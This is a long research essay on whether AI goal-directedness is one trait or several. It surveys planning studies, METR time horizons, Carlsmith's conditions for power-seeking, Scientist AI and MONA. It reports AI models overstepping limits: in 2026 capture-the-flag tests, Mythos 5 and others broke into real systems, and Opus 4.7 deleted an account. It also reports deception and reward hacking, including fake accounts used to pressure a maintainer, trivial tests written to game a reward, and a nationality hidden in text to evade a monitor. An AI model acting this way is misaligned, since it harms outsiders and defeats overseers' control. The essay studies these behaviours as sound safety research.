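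Both factors describe an agent's style and procedure, not its goals. GPT-5.1 had the lowest planfulness score, but an agent can score low by planning once at the start and then running a long batch of commands. Such an agent may plan further ahead, by Ngo's definition, than one that announces each command before running it. The factors also don't measure which outcome an agent is pursuing, how distant that outcome is, or whether the agent would stop if the outcome lost its value.

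Planfulness correlated with success at the tasks (0.38), but deliberation barely did (0.06). Planfulness also correlated only weakly (0.12) with how conscientious the models rated themselves on a personality questionnaire, so researchers can't measure it by asking the models.

### Ability and the use a model makes of it

To score a model's goal-directedness, Everitt and colleagues have to estimate how well it could do a task with full use of its abilities. They test each part of the task on its own and predict the whole from the results. For the two-block tower, the prediction works like this:

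1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, with as many noisy measurements as it wants, and record its errors.
2. Take a set of blocks from the tower task and add one of those errors, drawn at random, to each true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest and note their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The three possible towers measure 17, 16 and 15 cm, so random choice gives 16 cm on average. If the simulation picks the tallest pair 80% of the time and the next tallest 20% of the time, the model should reach 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 16 = 16.8 cm. If its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its score is

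(16.2 − 16) / (16.8 − 16) = 0.25

In a harder task, the model had to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how many arrangements the model could generate, how accurately it calculated their heights and how well it chose between them. In another version, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

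The models' goal-directedness scores differed from their task performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models at the whole task. The length of the conversation didn't fully explain such shortfalls. When Everitt and colleagues led Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

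Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when instructed to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of the performance expected from its measuring skill. One sentence in a prompt is unlikely to change how well a model can measure a block, so this is fairly direct evidence that ability and its use are causally separable.

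The method assumes that models try hard on the separate parts. Suppose the model in the example is also careless when its only task is to measure a block. Its predicted height might then drop from 16.8 to 16.4 cm, and its score would double to 0.5 even though it builds the same towers. A model that never tries hard could therefore look fully goal-directed. The models rank similarly across tasks, which suggests a general factor for effort. But Everitt and colleagues tested only eight models, far too few for factor analysis, and all of them are now well behind the best models.

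### Following a plan and making one

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need to plan. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

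Some decline is inevitable, because small risks of error add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

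The models did worse than this formula predicts from their early accuracy, because they made more mistakes per turn as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely a model was to make a mistake on turn 100. Very large models could handle a long record if it was correct, but past errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while large models that answered immediately could add up no more than six.

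Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied the opposite problem, where each step is easy but choosing the route is hard. Their agents answered questions by following links in a network of facts. For example, to find the country where a film's director was born, an agent might go from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace, then to the country it is in. The researchers made sure a correct route existed, kept the model and its scoring of links the same, and changed only how the agent used those scores.

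Agents that took the most promising link at each step got worse quickly as the routes got longer. Keeping several partial routes open helped only a little. Agents that first simulated where each link would lead did much better. Most of the drop in performance came from the first move. The methods did equally well when Wang and colleagues forced every agent to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when the forced link was tempting but wrong.

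Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is different from planning. They prove that an agent that ranks actions without considering what comes later can do arbitrarily badly. If A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, while B gives nothing now and 1,000 on the next step, such an agent may choose A, however large the later reward is. But a model that writes out the consequences of A and B before choosing isn't an agent of this kind, so the proof doesn't cover it. The diagnosis also relied mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The experiment does show that software around a model can add foresight that the model wasn't using. With this software, the small model often beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

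The two studies make it hard to treat planning and execution as a single trait, because each ability can fail when the task hardly requires the other. Neither study measured both abilities, so they don't show how closely planning and execution are related across models. They also don't meet Sternberg's test. Correcting the conversation record improved execution, but the experimenters supplied the plan, so the models did no planning that the correction could have affected. To meet the test, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task and check that correcting the record improves execution and simulating outcomes improves planning.

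Planning may itself have several parts. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, examined models' internal states for evidence that they plan ahead and retain alternatives. Before producing an answer, the models held information about later words when the task required it, but mostly about the next word when only local grammar mattered. They also kept some information about correct answers that they didn't give. Because how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, a profile with a single score for planning would have to name the task used to measure it.

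### What the length of a task measures

The best-known single number for AI agents is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long skilled people take on work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 at 50% reliability. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's 110 minutes.

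Several traits contribute to this number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Reliability is mostly execution, adapting to mistakes is a form of flexibility, and reasoning can help with planning. In the formula Sinha and colleagues use, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the achievable length from 69 steps to 138 without any improvement in planning. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its mistakes could make a similar gain. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes longer tasks with better control software, so the number partly reflects that software as well as the model.

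Persistence contributes less to an agent's time horizon than the term suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own, and that agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. An agent that gave up after 50 of those problems could therefore have the same time horizon as one that finished them all.

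A computer can check success on most of METR's tasks. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on them. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A week-long time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do whatever a person does in a week.

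Equal increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value behind a 40-hour estimate could then be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

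### The case for one factor

The best argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one ordinary benchmark tend to do well on the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. If skills as different as writing programs and answering science questions improve together, planning and execution might too, and a single score would then rank agents almost as well as a full profile.

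Studies have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but also found three separate factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but some benchmarks with similar content correlated more strongly than that factor could explain. A general factor also looks stronger when the tests resemble one another. For this reason, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) does not call its factor general intelligence, although the factor was stronger than the one psychologists find in people.

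These results are good evidence for a general factor of capability, whatever its cause, but much weaker evidence about goal-directedness, because the benchmarks measure only capability. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement of blocks almost perfectly but didn't fully use that skill in a larger task. Planfulness correlated with success at 0.38, which leaves about 86% of the variation in success unexplained (1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86). Nobody has yet measured all of Ngo's traits across a large set of models, so the traits may still share a general factor of their own.

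Even a very strong general factor does little to distinguish models of similar capability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the general factor explains 90% of the variance, but much of that comes from differences between weak and strong models. The next 7% separates models that are relatively good at school mathematics and short programs from those that are relatively good at competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

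## Which traits an argument for AI power-seeking needs

The main argument for expecting AI to seek power depends on an AI having several traits at once. A score for overall ability would be enough to judge an AI's risk only if these dangerous traits always came with ability.

The argument starts from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Goals as different as curing a disease and filling a warehouse would be easier to achieve with more money and computing power. But the thesis establishes only that power would help. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out what else must be true for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

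### Six conditions on planning and motives

Carlsmith describes four conditions on how the AI acts and two on what it cares about:

1. It can search through plans, choose between them and carry them out.
2. Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
3. It is coherent enough over time to complete the plan it chose.
4. The plans it considers include going rogue.
5. It cares at least a little about causing certain outcomes.
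6. It cares about outcomes far enough ahead that it would have time to gain power and use it.

A system can meet one of the first two conditions without the other. Ngo's oracle, for example, could plan an invasion on request without planning its own answers. People often fail the third condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and don't.

The fourth requires enough knowledge of the world to recognise routes to power and see what power would be good for. An AI with this knowledge might still not consider going rogue, either because its values steer it away from the idea or because it overlooks the option. In the first case it would be like an honest employee who never thinks of embezzling money and would reject the idea if she did. In the second it would be like a man with no conscience who fails to notice that he could profitably rob his elderly neighbour. Carlsmith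 thinks relying on the second would be more worrying, since our safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

The fifth condition is weak, since an AI can meet it while also caring about things other than outcomes, or even without ultimately caring about outcomes. For example, an AI might want only to act as an imaginary judge would approve, but if the judge would approve of causing some real outcome, power could help the AI cause it.

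The sixth depends on the AI's circumstances. If the AI has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, extra computing power might be useful in principle, but there may be no time to get it by hacking. Carlsmith expects most attempts to gain large amounts of power to take a lot of patience.

These conditions apply only to AI that seeks power as a means to other goals. Carlsmith accepts that an AI might also come to value power for its own sake, but sets this aside because it depends on how training shapes motives rather than on power being useful for most goals.

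### Whether going rogue is worth it

An AI could meet all six conditions and still behave well because it has better options. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to leave the country and live under a false identity. Her choice depends on how content she is with her current life (satisfaction), how much she wants a life on the run with the money (ambition), how much she objects to lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt (failure aversion).

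We can attach some made-up numbers to these attitudes. Say that her job is worth 60 to her, a successful theft 100 and a failed one 0, and that lying and stealing cost her 20 whether or not she succeeds. Then

value of trying to steal = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30

An employee who would steal only if her chance of success rose above 80% keeps her job while the odds are lower. Her employer could make theft less attractive by paying her more or by securing the payment system. Carlsmith calls changing an AI's options "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control". He thinks safety researchers have focused too much on extreme versions of both, such as an AI we could trust with unlimited power or safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies use both to prevent crime, by making it hard and by teaching children that it's wrong.

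The traditional argument for AI takeover skips most of this calculation by assuming that a superintelligent AI could take over easily and in many ways. Failure aversion then hardly matters, because failure is so unlikely. Inhibitions matter less too, since an AI that refuses to lie can look for a route to power that doesn't involve lying. The argument then depends only on whether the AI sees some advantage in having taken over. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over this easily if AI improves very quickly. But this isn't obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people would probably have used them to strengthen their defences.

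### How the lists compare

Most of Ngo's six traits have a counterpart among these conditions, though seldom an exact one.

| Ngo's trait | Closest condition in Carlsmith | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Considering rogue options | The AI must also think of using what it knows |
| Planning | Planning ability; behaviour driven by planning | One trait becomes two |
| Consequentialism | Concern for outcomes | A little concern can be enough |
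| Scale | Long enough horizon | Only distance in time counts |
| Coherence | Enough coherence to complete the plan | The AI can be inconsistent in other ways |
| Flexibility | None | |

Researchers should use separate tests for whether a model is able to plan and whether it plans when deciding what to do. Asking it to write a plan tests only its ability.

The absence of flexibility is more surprising, since an attempt to gain power would probably meet obstacles, and an AI that couldn't revise its plan would often fail. Flexibility arguably belongs with the incentives, because it raises the chance of success. An AI that knew it was inflexible would have less reason to try, though one that overestimated its abilities might try anyway.

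Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI used a simpler description with three parts: the system has advanced capabilities, it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands reasonably well what it could achieve by gaining power over people. The second part combines the ability to plan, the use of that ability, and concern for outcomes. The description doesn't treat time horizon as a separate trait. Carlsmith now thinks the report also left the AI's incentives too vague.

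Dung tentatively connects at least four of his five dimensions to the risk of AI disempowering humanity. Minimal goal-directedness is necessary, because aimless behaviour won't systematically accumulate power. Long-term planning is probably necessary too. Autonomy and efficacy matter because people can stop prompting a system, or stop acting on its advice, once they notice it is working against them. Intentionality could raise or lower the risk, because a system that reflects on its goals may be harder to predict, but some philosophers argue that it would be less prone to dangerous power-seeking.

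However, Dung doesn't think a lack of autonomy or efficacy would make a system safe. Such a system might deceive the people it depends on, or find ways to become more autonomous and effective. People might also deliberately use it to harm others. In the employee example, these two dimensions would mostly affect which options she has and how likely they are to work, while the other dimensions relate more to how she chooses.

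### Why an average misleads

If all six conditions are necessary, an AI that clearly fails one of them won't seek power in the way the argument describes, however well it meets the rest. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a system that scores 0.95 on five conditions and 0 on horizon averages 0.79, which is higher than the average of a system that scores 0.6 on all six. But only the second system could be dangerous in the way the argument describes.

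Taking the lowest rating is better than taking the average, but it still isn't quite right, because the conditions concern how much of a trait is enough. A one-week horizon is too short for an AI that would need three months to gain power and use it, but long enough for a more capable successor that could do so in two days. The successor would be more dangerous with the same horizon, so a fixed safety limit on the horizon could become too loose as capabilities improve.

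If a condition fails, that also protects us only from this kind of power-seeking. An agent can still do damage in a short task, as several did in 2026 when they broke into real systems during tests.

### An AI that predicts but wants nothing

One way to use the weakest-trait principle is to build a highly intelligent system that lacks goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. They claim that AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such risks.

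Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't, but it would acquire a preference if its developers weighted one category twice as heavily as another. Bengio and colleagues don't consider a language model goal-directed if it has only learned to predict human text, but they think further training on human feedback typically makes it goal-directed.

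The proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and data, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have. A real system would only approximate the correct probability.

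The design removes goal-directedness. It also reduces affordances, because the system can only output probabilities. Bengio and colleagues restrict both because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might fail. Even an AI on an isolated computer has some affordances, since it can influence the people who operate it. This is close to Dung's reason for thinking that low efficacy isn't enough.

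An honest prediction can also change the world, for instance if an election forecast affects the result. The system could avoid this by predicting what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

The missing trait is easy to add from outside, as it was with Ngo's oracle. A user could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the system to screen questions and answers, but acknowledge that technical safeguards can't prevent misuse without laws and international agreements.

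Another worry is that goals might emerge inside the predictor during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe two requirements meant to prevent this. The training data must separate "the author wrote X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements and goals instead of imitating them. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. They then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too high a risk of harm even with a guardrail:

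probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, we group randomly initialised predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

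The proof doesn't establish that R or C is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. The claim about C is weaker, because if predictors with hidden goals happened to learn faster, training could favour them without ever rewarding harm, and C might be enormous. They propose checking this by testing whether anything that training responds to can distinguish dangerous predictors from others that do equally well on the objective.

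The 2026 paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. Its guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that other people build around the predictor.

### Training that shortens the horizon

A different approach keeps the agent but changes how far ahead its training looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward an agent for an action and for the rewards that follow from it later. The agent can therefore learn a strategy whose early steps only make sense because of what they lead to, including strategies for tricking whoever awards the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

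ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future, made without seeing its actual results. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward for each test the code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

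In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training hid the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this agent's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

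The third was a grid game in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. Each box pushed in earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. If the intended solution takes ten steps, it earns 0.9. An agent that blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole might take 25 steps but earn 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Agents with longer training horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

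These experiments help separate traits because both methods received the same feedback and differed only in training horizon. Shortening the horizon removed the tricks without removing the ability to do the task. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they don't show whether an agent trained with a short horizon can do a month's work. In the grid game, longer horizons also tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's approval was inaccurate.

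MONA partly answers Ngo's doubt that anyone could train a system to be competent over long periods without making it care about the long term. The foresight comes from the overseer rather than from the training. But MONA removes only one source of long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still pursue a long strategy because of a character it acquired in other training. The model also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it can still cheat in a single step, for instance by writing code that contains the expected answer to each test.

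The protection depends on approval being independent of results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Consulting better forecasters could cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve a trick the overseer didn't understand. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the choice of approval signal, because the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again if approval depends entirely on results.

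MONA may also make agents less capable. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its benefits in advance would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for 2025 systems, but presented it as an option for much more powerful ones.

### Why the traits may arrive together

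The best argument against counting on AI to lack one of these traits is that customers want work that requires all of them. People want AI to run a company or finish a week-long coding project, and Carlsmith points out that this already requires planning ability, behaviour driven by planning, enough coherence to finish and concern for the outcome.

The weakest-trait principle makes this argument stronger, because it applies to usefulness as well as danger. An agent that plans well but abandons its plans is nearly useless, so its developers gain most by improving its persistence. Developers would then have the strongest commercial incentive to add whichever trait was missing. If one developer left out a trait for safety, a competitor could sell a better product by adding it.

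The same training can also reward several traits at once, as Ngo argued about complex environments. Traits may also appear without anyone wanting them. Carlsmith suggests that an AI trained to be harmless might interpret harmlessness as minimising harm in the distant future, which would give it a very long time horizon.

If the traits share causes, multiplying their separate probabilities badly underestimates the risk. Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding for some future AI. If they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. If they all depend on the same training and demand, it could be close to 0.8.

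Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider a version of this objection, that useful AI has to run experiments and use tools, so a system without agency would lose out to its competitors. They reply that ordinary, inspectable software can take the actions while the predictor stays honest. This would make the system's goals easier to see, but the predictor and the software together would still be an agent. They leave the question of how to build such an agent safely for later work.

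The argument is more convincing for some conditions than for others. In 2025, Carlsmith thought existing agents already could plan, acted on their plans, behaved coherently and cared about outcomes, at least weakly. Agents have since become able to finish much longer tasks, which makes this harder to dispute. He also expects capable agents to understand how they could gain power, though a well-aligned one might never consider doing so.

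It is less certain that AI systems will have long time horizons. Helping a company grow over five years requires some concern for the future, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about outcomes indefinitely far ahead. Many valuable tasks are short. Some of these protect people from other AI, such as searching code for hidden vulnerabilities or judging whether an agent's next action is dangerous. A developer could therefore limit the horizon of systems that do short tasks without making them much less useful, even if agents that run companies need a longer one.

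He is least sure about the incentives, even for superintelligent AI. Customers want an AI that can plan for years, but not one that would rather seize power than do its job. Demand for the other traits doesn't by itself produce that preference, so the argument that traits arrive together doesn't apply to it. But developers would then be relying on the AI's motives and on their control over its options, which is riskier than relying on the AI being unable to carry out a long plan.

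Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries was already selecting for more autonomous and agentic systems. They think only global coordination can remove that pressure. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if a system without goals can provide many of the same benefits.

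## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

AI developers test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information called the flag. During several of these exercises in 2026, models left the practice network and attacked real people and organisations. None seemed to have a goal beyond the exercise, and some had seen strong evidence that their targets were real. Researchers have since replayed the incidents with small changes, making it easier to tell which traits of goal-directedness contributed.

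### Four incidents at Anthropic

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents, each involving a different model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 lost contact with their targets and broke into unrelated systems.

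Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed other copies of the model each of its tool results separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

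Anthropic then replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. When the tool's output included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never followed its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

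When Anthropic asked, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that it was attacking a real company, but in 75% of its answers to another question it said that it had permission. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the company's system (67% of replays, against 69% without the evidence). A notice prohibiting access reduced this rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

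The internal research model had stopped attacking one company after recognising its name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the model's surroundings were real into its reasoning, the model stopped every time.

### The UK replay study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a separate incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted 9 of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says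 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI's own summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about its target. Their experiment had four steps:

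1. They took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it submitted the code, and corrected words that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
2. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, making 225 runs per model.
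4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

Once it was given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued attacking in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. A model with an 89% chance of attacking in each run would attack in all 25 only about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the clarifications can't have had much effect on whether it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

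Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite saying, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

These replays all began with an attack already under way. The researchers also ran 100 simulated exercises with varied scenarios to find out how often models would start an attack.

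| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
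| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5 often continued an attack it found in its notes, but it almost never reached that stage when it started from an ordinary exercise.

The newer Claude models clearly behaved better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Anthropic's September assessment gives some support to the training explanation, because adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still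 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These figures are higher than the institute's partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and the program running the simulation was set up to provoke them.

### Scoring the traits

The incidents support a rating on some traits much better than on others.

| Trait | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
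| Planning | High | Mythos 5 chose its plan within 70 actions and carried it out more than 1,300 actions later |
| Flexibility | High about means, low about whether to continue | It replaced methods that failed, but didn't reconsider the plan when evidence showed that its targets were real |
| Persistence | High, but partly due to the set-up | Runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and some models would have stopped if they could |
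| Scale | No sign of a horizon beyond the task | Anthropic found no goals other than the flag |
| Self-awareness | Uneven | Models often recognised facts about their situation only when someone asked |

A model that tries new methods when one fails, but never checks whether it should continue, is more dangerous than a model that is rigid in both respects. Averaging the two kinds of flexibility would hide this risk by making Mythos 5 look moderately flexible.

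Persistence is harder to score because it depended on what the models were allowed to do. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task as soon as it realised the task was impossible, and tried seven more times later, but a software fault prevented it. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if something had broken. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. A developer could therefore have reduced this model's persistence without retraining it, by giving it a way to stop.

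Mythos 5's persistence seems to come partly from its own recent activity. When Anthropic reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. This may explain why one explicit line worked in Anthropic's experiment while 16 clarifications failed in the institute's. Anthropic's line was in the latest output and came before the model had committed to its plan. The institute's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of an attack already in progress.

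### Whether danger requires long-term goals

These agents did harm while pursuing an outcome at most a day or two away, so an agent can be dangerous without a long horizon. Seeking resources doesn't require a long horizon either. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and other people's credentials because they would help it reach the flag, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

This is compatible with Carlsmith's condition of a long enough time horizon, because Mythos 5 could get the access it was seeking within hours. Taking over a country would presumably take longer, and the incidents don't show whether an AI could do that without long-term goals.

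The models may also have had longer-term goals that didn't show. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents, but a model with a hidden goal might have no reason to reveal it during a hacking exercise. Still, the goal of completing the task is enough to explain everything they did.

### Four kinds of self-awareness

Ngo lists self-awareness as a single trait, but recent results suggest that in AI models it involves at least four abilities, which may differ in strength.

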